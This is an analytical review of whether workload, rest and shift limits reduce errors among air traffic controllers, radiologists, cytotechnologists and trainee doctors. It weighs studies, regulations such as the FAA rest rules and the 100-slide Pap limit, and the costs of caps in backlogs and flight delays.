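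In the accounts, handovers were rushed when a colleague was brought in to help and the sector or position had to be split, typically because the controller asked too late or the supervisor acted too late. The accounts mentioned no outside pressure to hurry when one controller relieved another for a break. Rushed handovers are therefore a bigger problem for a load limit than for a time-on-task limit, because a load limit forces a split while traffic is building.

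### Would shorter turns prevent errors?

A time-on-task limit replaces tired controllers with rested ones, but each replacement adds a handover. Bailey's figures allow a rough estimate of the balance.

A two-hour limit would have changed little at these centers. Only 3% of turns lasted longer than two hours, and controllers made two of the 290 errors after the two-hour mark.

A one-hour limit would have cut short 510,628 turns and added at least as many handovers, a 37% increase. Controllers made 58 errors in the second hour. If fresh colleagues had done that work at the error rate of the first half hour, which already includes any harm from handovers, they would have made about 49, so the limit would have prevented about nine of the 290 errors. Allowing for chance, the effect could range from 26 fewer errors to eight more.

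More frequent breaks could still help controllers later in the shift, but an index of minutes since the last handover can't measure that. Extra breaks should add less handover risk in radiology than in air traffic control, because a radiologist who takes over a list of unread scans doesn't have to pick up moving traffic or a half-finished plan.

### How US rules on rest have changed

Controller fatigue has been a public issue since at least 2011, when the FAA promised reforms after nearly a dozen incidents involving controllers, according to PBS's *FAA controllers working exhausting schedules*. It drew attention again in late 2023, after *New York Times* reports of exhausted controllers and a series of close calls. The FAA convened three sleep and fatigue experts, Mark Rosekind, Erin Flynn-Evans and Charles Czeisler, who reported in April 2024. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller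 Workforce Imperative* (2025) describes the panel's findings and the FAA's response.

The panel's main concern was a schedule that controllers call the "rattler". In a typical version, a controller starts at 1:30 p.m. on two days and at 7 a.m. on the next two, then returns at 11 p.m. on the fourth day for a midnight shift. Many controllers like it because it fits the week's work into less than five days and leaves more than 80 hours off. But they get only eight hours off before the midnight shift, in the middle of the day, when it is hard to sleep. In FAA surveys, some controllers reported as little as three hours of sleep before that shift.

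On the day the panel's report came out, the FAA ordered at least 10 hours off between shifts and 12 before a midnight shift (FAA, 2024). The previous minimum was eight hours, according to CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts* (2024), though the National Academies write that the FAA had already raised it to nine. The FAA and the controllers' union then agreed to also require 12 hours off after a midnight shift and to limit consecutive overtime assignments. The new rest periods took effect at all facilities in January 2025.

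These minimums rule out the schedule described above. A controller who finishes at 3 p.m. can no longer start a midnight shift at 11 p.m. The change from afternoon to morning shifts leaves nine and a half hours off, which is also half an hour too few. The FAA and the union set up one group to plan the end of such schedules in 2026 and another to recommend minimum lengths for breaks during shifts.

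Other rules require 30 hours off in every seven days and allow no more than six workdays in a row. The National Academies also urge the FAA to study periods on position of more than two hours without a break. The FAA's guideline of no more than five hours on position in an eight-hour shift is an average for planning staffing, and individual controllers may exceed it.

Facilities have often broken existing scheduling rules. The FAA found more than 4,000 violations in its published schedules for 2024, including too little time off between shifts and too many workdays in a row. Most facilities used scheduling software that blocked only a few kinds of violation. The expert panel also found many violations in the first ten weeks of that year, mostly minor but some egregious.

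### Has more rest reduced errors?

The case for longer rest comes mainly from sleep research. People who sleep too little, or work when their body clocks promote sleep, perform worse on tasks that need sustained attention, and there is little reason to think controllers are exempt. The research doesn't show how many errors a particular rule would prevent.

In a statement reported by PBS, the union disputed the case against the rattler, citing 2009 NASA research as evidence that the schedule produced fewer periods of fatigue risk if controllers got proper rest. But according to the National Academies, past comparisons covered only schedules then in use, some of which were also tiring, and did not include less tiring alternatives.

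Neither the National Academies' chapter on safety nor the two FAA studies of time on position cite any before-and-after study in which a change to controllers' hours, breaks or rest reduced errors. Bailey and colleagues found no documented evaluation of past efforts to prevent errors early in a turn on position. The FAA has had a program for managing controllers' fatigue since 2011, but the expert panel could not tell whether anyone had evaluated it. The program had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff for 30 initiatives.

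The 2025 rest rules will be hard to evaluate because every facility adopted them at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Error counts also vary a lot for other reasons. En route centers recorded an average of 1,221 losses of separation a year in 2017–19, then 961 in 2022 and 1,026 in 2023, all before the new rules. A 10% fall in 2025 would be smaller than the earlier drop and could have many causes. If the FAA had first introduced the rules at a random half of its facilities, it could have compared the two halves over the same months.

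Even then, researchers would need to know how much controllers slept. A controller with 12 hours off in the daytime may still sleep badly, and one who works an extra day of overtime each week may lose any benefit from longer gaps between shifts.

### Do short-staffed facilities make more errors?

Broach and Dollar (2002), *Relationship of Employee Attitudes and Supervisor-Controller Ratio to En Route Operational Error*, is an FAA study that often comes up in this debate. It compared 21 en route centers in 1997 and 2000, and measured the number of supervisors, not a shortage of controllers. Centers with more supervisors per controller had fewer errors per flight, with a correlation of −0.54. Judging by their model, a center with one supervisor for every nine controllers would have about 0.6 more errors per 100,000 operations than a center with one for every six or seven, which is a large difference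 compared with the average of 1.2.

A link between supervisor staffing and errors is plausible because supervisors decide when to split a sector or bring in a second controller. However, Broach and Dollar treated each center's two years as separate observations. Errors across the FAA rose from 754 in 1997 to 1,145 in 2000, partly because of better reporting and more traffic. If centers were also losing supervisors over those years, the correlation could appear even if supervisors made no difference. Comparing centers within each year would help settle this. The Center for Naval Analyses had earlier found little correlation between supervisor ratios and errors, and attributed the errors mainly to complex sectors.

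The employee survey in the same study has similar limits. Centers where staff thought better of their equipment and of how managers handled performance had fewer errors. But only 41% of staff responded in 1997 and 33% in 2000, and frequent errors could also have lowered staff's opinion of management.

The National Academies' study had much better data on staffing but could not link it to errors. From 2010 to 2024, the controller workforce shrank by 13% while traffic grew by 4%. By 2024, 31% of facilities were more than 10% below the FAA's staffing standard. Overtime rose from 2% to 9% of hours worked. The committee had planned to use overtime as a sign of strain at short-staffed facilities, but overtime also rose at facilities with plenty of staff. The correlation between staffing and overtime was weak (the chapter gives both −0.36 and −0.40).

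At 71 facilities, traffic fell by an average of 14% between 2019 and 2024 and staffing rose by 16% relative to the standard, yet overtime per controller rose by 82%. One of them, the tower at Columbus, Ohio, scheduled 26 or 27 controllers a day when the FAA's software called for 18 to 22, and some complained of mandatory six-day weeks with "nothing to do" on their overtime days. Such unneeded overtime is a poor use of tired people and may add to the risk of underload. EUROCONTROL's *Study Report on Selected Safety Issues for Staffing ATC Operations* (2006) lists overstaffing as a hazard because of underload, though its evidence comes from interviews rather than error rates.

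Estimates of controllers' hours also differ widely. Aerospace America reports a union figure that 41% of controllers work ten hours a day, six days a week, which is 120 hours per two-week pay period. The National Academies found that only 6% of time sheets in the first nine months of the 2024 fiscal year showed at least 96 hours. The union figure may be a garbled version of an older one, that controllers at about 40% of *facilities* worked six days in a row at least once a month in 2022. The heaviest schedules were concentrated in a few places. At nine facilities, including the New York en route center, more than a fifth of time sheets showed at least 96 hours.

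National safety figures don't show a clear effect of understaffing. Losses of separation per flight were 17% lower in 2023 than in 2017–19, and the rate of serious runway incursions was about the same as before the pandemic. These figures don't prove that thin staffing is safe, because facilities may restrict flights when they are short of controllers, which would limit errors but cause delays. National averages can also hide problems at the worst-staffed facilities.

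The controllers' union, NATCA (2025), rejected the National Academies' study. The union estimates that the FAA is about 3,800 controllers short and blames the staffing model the study used. If the model sets its targets too low, some facilities the committee counted as well staffed were short of people, which could explain part of their overtime. Low targets would not explain why Columbus scheduled more people than its traffic required.

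The FAA could test the effect of staffing directly. It holds confidential incident reports, staffing records and data on which positions were open at the time. It could compare each incident with similar periods without incidents at the same facility. A National Academies committee asked for research linking staffing to safety in 2014, and its successor repeated the request in 2025.

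## Where limits were imposed, did reviewers catch more?

No study has shown that reviewers caught more after limits were imposed. In radiology, professional bodies have mostly offered advice, and no published study appears to have tested a cap on reading rates or shift volume. US law caps how many Pap tests a laboratory worker may screen in a day. In two small studies, screeners flagged fewer abnormal slides when they worked faster, even at a pace the law allows, but this doesn't show that the cap raised the catch rate. Two large randomized trials tested limits on trainee doctors' hours, and patients fared about as well under the looser rules as under the stricter ones.

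### Advice on reading rates in radiology

In 2012, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended that radiologists read at most two complex CT or MRI examinations an hour, and at most six of any kind. The Japanese College of Radiology recommended a maximum of four an hour in 2022. In 2024, Ivanovic and colleagues cited both figures, proposed a limit of 19–26 examinations a shift, and wrote that the American College of Radiology had issued no comparable guideline. All of these limits are recommendations without legal force.

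The British figures are also out of date. RCR's *Radiology reporting figures for service planning 2022* replaced them with averages for planning staffing. In a four-hour session, the averages are 16 CT scans of one body part (four an hour), 8 CT scans that cover three body parts (two an hour), or 80 plain X-rays (20 an hour). RCR tells departments not to use the averages to manage individuals or to set a minimum or maximum, because reading speeds vary widely and are poorly related to accuracy.

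The records behind these averages suggest that a single hourly limit would be hard to apply. In the East Midlands, radiologists took an average of 15 minutes to report a CT scan of one body part during office hours, but 7 minutes when they read such scans in their own time for a fee per scan. A cap of four an hour would match the office-hours average but cut output in the paid sessions by more than half. The fee may not explain the whole gap, since radiologists probably face more interruptions during office hours and the mix of cases may differ.

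*Towards equity*, a study of radiology services in South Africa, reports that the Australian and New Zealand college recommends a yearly threshold of 12,000 examinations. That is about 52 a day over 230 working days, with X-rays and MRI scans counted alike. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that radiology societies have no formal evidence-based recommendations on night and weekend schedules.

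A Chinese hospital described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* limits radiologists to 12 consecutive working hours and requires 48 hours off after a night shift. The study didn't compare them with radiologists who worked without such limits, so it can't show whether the rules helped.

### Should radiologists have mandatory limits?

Frank Lexa, chief medical officer of the American College of Radiology's leadership institute, called for national workload limits in a 2021 opinion article. According to Health Imaging's *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits*, he proposed shifts of at most ten hours and hourly limits that vary by type of examination. He cited studies that link heavy caseloads to errors, and argued that exhaustion also damages radiologists' health. The health argument could justify shorter shifts even if they didn't raise the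 catch rate.

A group of radiologists and vision scientists replied in 2022 that no study justifies any particular workload limit. They accept that accuracy must fall at some workload and that regulation may eventually be necessary. But they point out that radiologists differ in how fast they can read accurately, and that the right pace also depends on the type of scan and how sick the patients are. Better training could make a limit obsolete. They also warn that slower reading could leave a backlog of unread scans and lead radiologists to second-guess correct findings, which would add false alarms.

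The backlog is a serious objection, because a cap doesn't help patients whose scans go unread. There is less evidence on false alarms. In Christensen's study, trainees' late findings were more often false than real, but that doesn't show what happens when a rule makes experienced radiologists slow down.

The demand for a scientifically justified number may be impossible to meet. If risk rises smoothly with workload, no experiment will find a point where reading becomes unsafe. Setting a cap would then mean judging how much reading capacity to give up for each additional finding. Lexa also wants limits based on data, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether to act before better data exist.

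To make his case, Lexa would need a trial in which some departments adopt a cap and others don't, with independent second readings of a random sample of scans from each. The departments with a cap would have to catch more abnormalities, and the benefit would have to exceed the harm to patients whose readings were delayed. His opponents would need to show that radiologists who set their own pace slow down or stop when their accuracy drops, or that delays and false alarms under a cap outweigh the extra findings. A rule can set individual limits, as US law does for people who screen Pap tests, so the variation between radiologists doesn't settle the dispute.

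### How the 100-slide limit works

A Pap test checks cells from the cervix for changes that could lead to cancer. A cytotechnologist screens the slides under a microscope and passes suspicious ones to a pathologist. In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. Some paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) describes how the report helped lead to a 1988 law that limits each screener to 100 slides a day. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a national committee on the subject, told Paxton that regulators chose the original limits "without any scientific backing".

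The rule caps both volume and rate. The limit of 100 slides applies to eight hours of screening and shrinks in proportion for shorter days, so someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. This allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide, and in theory screening faster than that would break the rule even at a laboratory with very few slides.

Every six months, the pathologist in charge must also assess each screener and set a personal limit of 100 or lower. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, estimated that 95–99% of screeners get the maximum. Perhaps nearly all of them can handle that workload, but the assessments may also be too weak to identify those who can't.

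One of the checks is rescreening 10% of the slides that a screener called negative. Suppose a screener examines 6,000 slides in six months and misses 60 of the 600 abnormal ones. The 10% sample would include about six of the misses. If the second screener catches 30% of them, a published estimate for rescreening, the laboratory would find about two, which is too few to decide whether someone should screen 80 slides a day or 100. Comparing how often each screener flags a slide gives the laboratory more data, but a low rate could mean either missed abnormalities or fewer false alarms.

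When a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory must rescreen all of that day's slides. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch a violation itself. He found violations by checking the records with a calculator, and the laboratories were always surprised.

### Machine-assisted slides

Many laboratories use imaging systems that pick out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. The ThinPrep system selects 22 fields of view. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in them, they can report the slide as negative. Otherwise they must examine the whole slide, which is called full manual review.

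Since 2010, regulators have counted a slide as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, and as one and a half if it also gets a full review. A screener who fully reviews a share r of slides can therefore examine

100 ÷ (0.5 + r)

slides in an eight-hour day. That allows 143 slides if 20% get a full review, and 189 if 3% do, the lowest share reported in the literature. The count reflects the extra work of a full review, but it also means that a screener who orders fewer of them may handle more slides.

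When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep system in 2003, it set a limit of 200 slides a day. The supporting trial had eight screeners. Elsheikh, a pathologist who later led a professional task force on workload, notes that the highest daily average, 230 slides, came from someone who screened for only 4.2 hours a day. That person actually screened about 120 slides a day, and the figure was scaled up to eight hours. At the laboratory where people screened for nearly eight hours a day, the average was 109.

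Elsheikh also estimates that at 200 slides a day, each slide would get 144 seconds, including 91 for handling it and using the computer. The remaining 53 seconds would allow 2.4 seconds for each of the 22 fields, with no time for breaks or full reviews.

### What happened when screeners sped up

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) followed three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory for eight weeks. The three had between 2.5 and 18.5 years of experience and examined 9,667 Pap tests with the ThinPrep system. They worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to aim for a pace about 15% faster still. The laboratory relieved them of all other duties, and colleagues rescreened every slide.

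| | Usual pace | Highest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Slides per hour | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides flagged as abnormal, as published | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| High-grade changes found | 24 in 2,795 slides | 24 in 3,107 slides |
| Misses found by rescreening, relative to abnormal slides | 3.8% | 7.0% |

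The published fall in the share of slides flagged as abnormal, from 10.4% to 8.3% (p < 0.001), doesn't match the paper's counts. Its summary lists 300 abnormal slides among 3,107 at the highest pace, which is 9.7%, a drop that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The counts for individual screeners add up to 267, or 8.6%, which would be a significant fall (p = 0.02). Those counts match the percentages printed beside them, so 8.6% is probably closer to the true figure. Much of the fall came from the fastest screener, who flagged 11.7% of slides at the usual pace and 8.5% at the highest. The changes for the other two were small enough to be chance.

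Flagging fewer slides could also mean raising fewer false alarms, so the rescreening results are a better guide to the catch rate. Colleagues who rescreened the slides found 11 misses among those first read at the usual pace and 21 among those read at the highest pace (p = 0.08). If rescreening finds only 30% of misses, the true miss rate rose from about 11% to between 19% and 21%, depending on which count of abnormal slides is right. The paper also reports p < 0.01 after tripling the misses to allow for those that rescreening didn't find, but that assumption adds no data, so 0.08 is the figure to use.

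The screeners seem to have raised their decision threshold. In interviews, they said they had ignored subtle clues that would normally prompt a full review. Among slides they labeled "atypical", an ambiguous category, the share that tested positive for human papillomavirus rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. The virus causes most cervical cancer, so this suggests they were saving the label for more convincing cases.

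The paper's main explanation for the misses is that fewer slides got a full manual review. Once a screener passes a slide on the basis of 22 fields, nobody examines the rest of it unless it happens to be rescreened. The screener who cut full reviews the least also had the smallest fall in flagged slides, but the one who cut them the most did not have the largest fall. The cause could also run the other way, because a screener who overlooks an abnormal field will order fewer full reviews. Three screeners are too few to separate cause from effect.

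The study has other weaknesses. The fast weeks always came last, so a change in the patients could have affected the results. The screeners also knew that colleagues would check every slide, which may have made them less careful. They said they could not have kept up the pace routinely. Two used timers, and all three treated the target as a quota although the researchers had told them it wasn't one.

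Even so, their fastest work was within the legal limit. At 118.5 slides a day, with 20.1% fully reviewed, their workload counts as 83 slides under the 2010 rule, which sets a cap of 100.

Levi, Elsheikh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three screeners and a different imaging system. As the workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, the share of slides given a full review fell from 38% to 19%, and the share flagged as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5% (p < 0.001). The effect was larger than in the Indianapolis study, but the design has most of the same weaknesses.

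### Is there a safe number of slides?

Andrew Renshaw and Elsheikh looked for a safe workload by comparing studies of manual and machine-assisted screening. Elsheikh (2015) describes the three ranges they found, with every slide counted as one:

- Below 60 slides a day, workload did not affect accuracy.
- From 60 to 103, screeners consistently found more high-grade changes with the imaging system than without it.
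- Above 103, the imaging system no longer gave them an advantage.

These ranges come from different laboratories, whose staff and patients may also have differed. The advantage disappeared above 103 slides, but screeners didn't necessarily do worse than they would have by hand.

Renshaw and Elsheikh (2011), in *Predicting screening sensitivity from workload in gynecologic cytology*, put the start of the decline lower for slides screened by hand, at about 30 a day. With the ThinPrep system, they found that the catch rate began to fall when the number of slides per day multiplied by the share that are abnormal reached about 7, which is 70 slides a day if 10% are abnormal. They caution that individual screeners probably vary widely. The formula can't hold when abnormalities are very rare, because if 0.5% of slides were abnormal, the decline would not start until 1,400 slides a day.

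In 2011, the American Society of Cytopathology's task force, which Elsheikh chaired, recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day under the official count, which equals 100 actual slides if 20 get a full review. It also recommended at most seven hours of Pap screening a day and full reviews of at least 15% of slides, or twice the percentage that are abnormal if that is higher. The full-review minimum directly limits the shortcut the Indianapolis screeners took, but a screener could meet it by choosing slides that are quick to review. The recommendations are not legally binding.

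New York's legal limit is stricter than the federal one but may soon be relaxed. Under the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026), a screener may examine 80 Pap slides in 24 hours, or up to 96 with the laboratory director's approval. In August 2026, the department proposed raising the limit to 100 for everyone and removing the approval requirement. Laboratories would still have to reassess each screener's personal limit at least every six months. The published revisions include no reason for the higher limit and no data on missed abnormalities.

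If New York makes the change, researchers could compare missed abnormalities there before and after it. They could use California, which also had an 80-slide limit when Paxton wrote, as a comparison. This would test the cap itself only if enough New York screeners start to examine more than 80 slides a day.

### Did the law improve detection?

Moriarty told Paxton that workload limits were one of the main reasons the quality of Pap screening had risen since 1988. That is plausible for laboratories that had demanded more than 200 slides a day. But she also credited reviews of patients' earlier slides and closer attention to how often screeners flag abnormalities, so any improvement can't be attributed to the cap alone. No published study appears to compare how catch rates changed after the law at laboratories that had to cut their workloads and at those that didn't.

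The cap probably had little direct effect on most screeners. Thompson and Mason (2004), in *How Many Slides?*, surveyed 500 US cytotechnologists and received 244 valid responses. Respondents averaged 55 slides a day, and none reported exceeding the cap of 100. The law may have eliminated the highest workloads, though anyone breaking it had good reason not to say so. In Britain, screeners were limited to about 32 slides a day.

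A cap could raise workloads if managers treat it as a target. In 2010, the FDA warned laboratories not to use the maximum for imaging systems as an expected level of productivity. For a typical screener in the 2004 survey, a target of 100 would have nearly doubled the day's work.

### Trainee doctors' hours

US limits on trainee doctors' hours also followed a scandal, and the number chosen had not been tested. New York limited trainees to 80 hours a week in 1989, after the death of a young patient, Libby Zion, led to a malpractice case. Bertrand Bell, who headed the commission behind the rule, later wrote that he had chosen the number "on my porch". *Investigating the Scope of Resident Patient Care Handoffs within Neurosurgery* reports that the national body that accredits training programs adopted the 80-hour week in 2003 and limited first-year trainees to 16 hours in a row in 2011.

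A meta-analysis found that limits on trainees' hours did not consistently make patients safer, although trainees slept better and were less tired. Two large trials then tested the limits on shift length by randomly assigning whole training programs to the standard rules or to rules that allowed longer shifts. Both groups kept the 80-hour weekly limit.

The FIRST trial covered 117 surgical programs and about 139,000 patients. Death or serious complications affected 9.1% of patients under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard ones. The iCOMPARE trial covered 63 internal medicine programs and compared 30-day death rates with those of the year before. The rate fell from 12.6% to 12.5% under the flexible rules and from 12.7% to 12.2% under the standard ones. The difference between these changes met the trial's definition of "no worse", which allowed up to one percentage point.

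The accrediting body dropped the 16-hour limit in 2017. *Doctors’ Extended Shifts as Risk to Practitioner and Patient* notes that critics dispute the conclusions used to justify that decision. One reason for caution is that the iCOMPARE trial could not rule out an increase of up to about nine deaths per 1,000 patients.

The trials also provide little evidence about the 80-hour weekly limit, since it applied to every group. Longer shifts may have harmed some patients through fatigue and helped others by reducing handovers between doctors, and the results show only the net effect. Deaths and complications are a poor measure of missed findings, because senior doctors can correct a trainee's mistake before it harms the patient. A radiology trial would need to measure the catch rate directly.

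## What have limits cost in radiology and air traffic control?

Work above a workload cap has to be given to extra staff, delayed or refused. In radiology, the hospital whose data suggested a cap of 26 examinations a shift would probably need 30–45% more shifts to meet it, and radiologists are already scarce. Air traffic control has long had load limits, which mainly result in delayed flights. Airlines estimate that delays from a lack of control capacity and staff cost European airlines and passengers about €11 billion between 2015 and 2025.

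### How many more shifts would a cap of 26 need?

Ivanovic and colleagues proposed a limit of 19–26 examinations a shift but didn't estimate how many staff it would require. Shifts at their hospital averaged 34 examinations when nobody recorded an error and 47 when somebody did. Few shifts had a recorded error, so the overall average must be close to 34. If the department could fill every shift to exactly 26, it would need about 1.31 times as many shifts (34 ÷ 26).

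In practice it would need more, because the number of examinations per shift varies a lot (the standard deviation was about 19) and many shifts already fall below 26. If the numbers follow a bell curve with that average and spread, about 12 examinations per shift exceed the cap, averaged over all shifts. If quiet shifts take on none of this excess, new shifts have to absorb all of it.

| Assumption | Extra shifts | Radiologists needed for every 10 now |
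|---|---|---|
| Average of 34, work spread evenly | 31% | 13 |
| Average of 34, quiet shifts stay quiet | about 45% | 14–15 |
| Average of 47, work spread evenly | 79% | 18 |

The last row would suit a busier department than this one. All three assume that demand stays the same, new radiologists read as fast as current ones, and nobody works extra shifts.

Paid hours might rise less than the number of shifts. A radiologist who reads 34 examinations in a nine-hour day spends about 16 minutes on each, so reading a capped load of 26 at the same pace would take about seven hours. If the hospital paid for seven-hour shifts and spread the work evenly, its total paid hours wouldn't change, but the cap would shorten the working day without adding time per examination. To give radiologists about 21 minutes per examination, the hospital has to pay for the full nine hours.

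On the most favorable reading of the hospital's error rates, the cap would take 12 to 17 extra shifts to prevent one recorded error. The true number could be far lower, since the hospital probably recorded only one error in every 8 to 25. If the cap prevented unrecorded errors in the same proportion, it would take between half a shift and two shifts to prevent each error. The number could also be higher, because volume may not cause the whole difference in error rates.

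The hospital began by adjusting workflow to reduce the most extreme shifts, without adding any shifts, and left the 19–26 range as a longer-term goal. Spreading the work evenly can bring the busiest shifts down toward 34 but cannot bring the average down to 26. Ivanovic and colleagues also cite a survey of 42 heads of academic neuroradiology divisions, who on average put the best shift volume at 25–33. A cap of 33 would need only 3% more shifts if the department spread the work evenly.

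### Are there enough radiologists?

A national cap of this kind would require more radiologists than the United States is projected to gain by 2055. The American College of Radiology describes projections in which the workforce grows by 20.9% by then if radiologists keep leaving at the rate seen since the pandemic. Imaging would grow by between 17% (MRI) and 25% (CT) over the same period, which would use up nearly all the new capacity. Other specialties and hospitals may have lighter shifts than the neuroradiologists did, so the national increase needed might be smaller than 31%.

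The share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year also rose, from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. It had already reached 2.0% by 2019, so the pandemic explains only part of the rise. Subspecialists, such as neuroradiologists, were 37% more likely to leave than generalists.

Heavy workloads may be one reason radiologists are leaving, and if so, a cap would recover some of its cost by keeping people in the job. The evidence is indirect. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* found that on-call work increased fourfold between 2006 and 2020, and it describes long shifts and high workloads as a possible cause of burnout. More than 45% of radiologists reported burnout in a survey cited by Hall (2026) in *Rising Imaging Volume in Radiology*. But the College writes only that radiologists are leaving "perhaps due to burnout", and neither the survey nor the departure figures compare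 people with heavy and light workloads.

Even if a cap greatly reduced departures, it would fill a staffing gap slowly. If it brought the annual departure rate back down from 2.5% to 1.1%, it would keep about 14 more radiologists per 1,000 each year, and a department would need about two decades to fill a 31% gap that way.

A cap might also replace one source of distress with another. David Larson, a radiologist at Stanford, told Hall that it is "incredibly demoralizing" to face a stack of scans that are days or weeks old and to leave behind a list just as long. A capped radiologist would face the same backlog if the hospital didn't hire more staff.

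### Radiology reports are already slower

The best national figures on delay come from Eric Christensen and colleagues' 2026 study of Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for people over 65. According to the abstract in InsuranceNewsNet's *New Findings in Managed Care* (2026), they matched 2,578,953 outpatient scans from 2014–2023 with the claims that radiologists filed for reading them. The average time between scan and reading rose 113%, from 0.091 to 0.193 calendar days. It rose 318% for CT, 256% for MRI, 140% for ultrasound and 63% for X-rays and fluoroscopy.

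Some coverage converts these averages into hours. Radiology Business' *Imaging interpretation turnaround times more than double over a decade* reports that the typical wait grew from 2 hours 11 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes. The claims can't show waits in hours because they record dates but not times. A scan read after ten minutes and one read after nine hours both count as zero days if they fall on the same date. An average of 0.193 days means that most scans were read the same day and at most 19% waited until the next day or longer. *Turnaround Times for Radiology Reports* (Hall, 2026) notes that the share that waited at least a day grew 2.5-fold.

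The timing suggests a shortage of capacity. Delays barely changed until 2021, and 87% of the increase through 2023 came in 2022 and 2023. An update in Imaging Technology News (2026) reports a further 27% rise in 2024, which brings the total increase since 2014 to 177%. (AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* gives the 2024 rise as 33.4%, but that figure is 2024's share of the ten-year increase.) Christensen's team concludes that the workforce has probably reached its limit. This is a reasonable inference, though claims data can't show how hard radiologists were working.

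England and Ireland also have backlogs. England aims for radiologists to report every scan within four weeks, but there is no penalty for missing the target, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. Ireland has about 6.5 radiologists per 100,000 people, compared with a European Union median of 11.5, according to *Review of the Irish Radiology Workforce* (Sogiawalla, 2026). Fewer than half of Irish sites met their own standard of finishing 90% of outpatient reports within 10 days and 90% of emergency CT and MRI reports within 12 hours. That compliance figure appears to come from a 2017 workforce review and may be out of date.

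A cap without extra staff would add to such backlogs every day. If 34 scans arrive per shift and the radiologist may read only 26, eight are left over. After 20 shifts the backlog is 160 scans, or just over six shifts of work.

Hospitals would look for ways around this. AuntMinnie lists moonlighting, longer hours, more weekend work and bringing back retired staff as measures that practices may already have tried to reduce rising delays. Retirees would add capacity, but the other measures mostly give the extra work to the same tired people, so a cap on each shift would achieve little without a limit on total hours. A hospital could instead send its overflow to a teleradiology company, but shifts at the one Hanna and colleagues studied averaged 68 examinations.

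### What can a late report cost a patient?

While a scan showing a brain bleed waits to be read, the patient is no better off than if a radiologist had read it and missed the bleed. A miss may go unnoticed for years but affects few patients, while a backlog delays treatment for everyone in it who is ill.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show something serious, and a cap raises the catch rate from 90% to 92%. Radiologists then find 46 of the 50 instead of 45. If the cap also delays every report by a week, all 46 diagnoses come a week late. That might be a good trade for slow-growing tumors, but it would be a terrible one for bleeds and blood clots.

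Hospitals usually read the most urgent scans first, which avoids much of the harm, but this works only if somebody knows which scans are urgent. Sogiawalla cites a British study in which patients with critical findings on chest X-rays had been waiting in the ordinary queue. Software that sorted the X-rays by urgency cut the reporting delay for critical findings from 11.2 days to 2.7.

Few published figures measure how delays affect patients. AuntMinnie's *Imaging exam interpretation times show sharp increase* links late reports to longer hospital stays and higher costs, but the Medicare study didn't track patient outcomes. It did find that reports took 56% longer in the lowest-income communities than in the highest-income ones in 2014–2020, and 121% longer in 2021–2023. A cap that lengthened the queue could widen that gap further.

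### How air traffic control limits the load

Air traffic managers can usually see an overload coming hours in advance, because airlines file a plan for each flight. They keep the load within limits in four main steps:

1. The organization that runs a sector declares its capacity, typically as the number of aircraft that may enter in an hour or be in the sector at once. Airports have hourly limits on arrivals and departures.
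2. Managers add up the flight plans and forecast how many aircraft will reach each sector, and when.
3. If the forecast exceeds the capacity, they first look for more capacity or another route. They may split the sector between two controllers, if enough are on duty.
4. If that isn't enough, they assign later takeoff times. The affected aircraft wait at their departure airports, possibly hundreds of miles from the busy sector.

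Staffing matters at the third step. A center that can't staff two sectors has to run them as one, which lowers their combined capacity, so flights wait on the ground even though the airspace has plenty of room. Splitting the sector early also avoids a rushed handover while traffic is building.

Small overloads produce long delays. If a sector can accept 40 aircraft an hour, and airlines plan 48 for one hour and 30 an hour after that, eight aircraft are waiting at the end of the first hour. The sector then has room for ten extra aircraft an hour, so the queue takes another 48 minutes to clear. The delays across all flights total about 430 minutes.

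### What the delays cost in Europe

EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) puts the average delay from flow restrictions at 2.4 minutes per flight in 2025, 17% less than in 2024. En-route restrictions accounted for 1.7 minutes, nearly twice the European Union's target of 0.9. These averages are small because most flights have no delay. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts 7.3 million delayed flights between 2015 and 2025, or 7% of the total, and 112 million minutes of delay, about 15 minutes per delayed flight.

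Shortages of capacity and staff cause most en-route delay. Their share was 61% in a December week covered by EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2025) and 79% in a week covered by the March edition of *European Aviation Overview* (2026). Both were quiet weeks, with less than half a minute of en-route delay per flight. During the summer peak of June–August 2025, French airspace had 3.6 minutes of en-route delay per flight, and EUROCONTROL's *Special #FlashBriefing* (2025) attributes well over half of it to capacity and staffing.

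IATA also estimates that 111.5 million minutes of delay from 2015 to October 2025 cost €16.1 billion, or about €144 a minute, as reported in AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions*. Airlines bore €87 of that, and the other €57 is the value of passengers' lost time. Capacity shortages accounted for 48% of the cost, staffing shortages for 23%, and strikes, which have nothing to do with protecting controllers from overload, for another 15%.

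At €144 a minute, the delay in the overloaded sector above would cost about €62,000 in one morning. This is only a rough guide, because a short delay probably costs less per minute than one that makes passengers miss connections. The price also depends on the method. IATA's later total is €17.5 billion for 112 million minutes, or €156 a minute. The extra half a million minutes are too few to account for the €1.4 billion increase. IATA lobbies for airlines, so it has a reason to choose high values.

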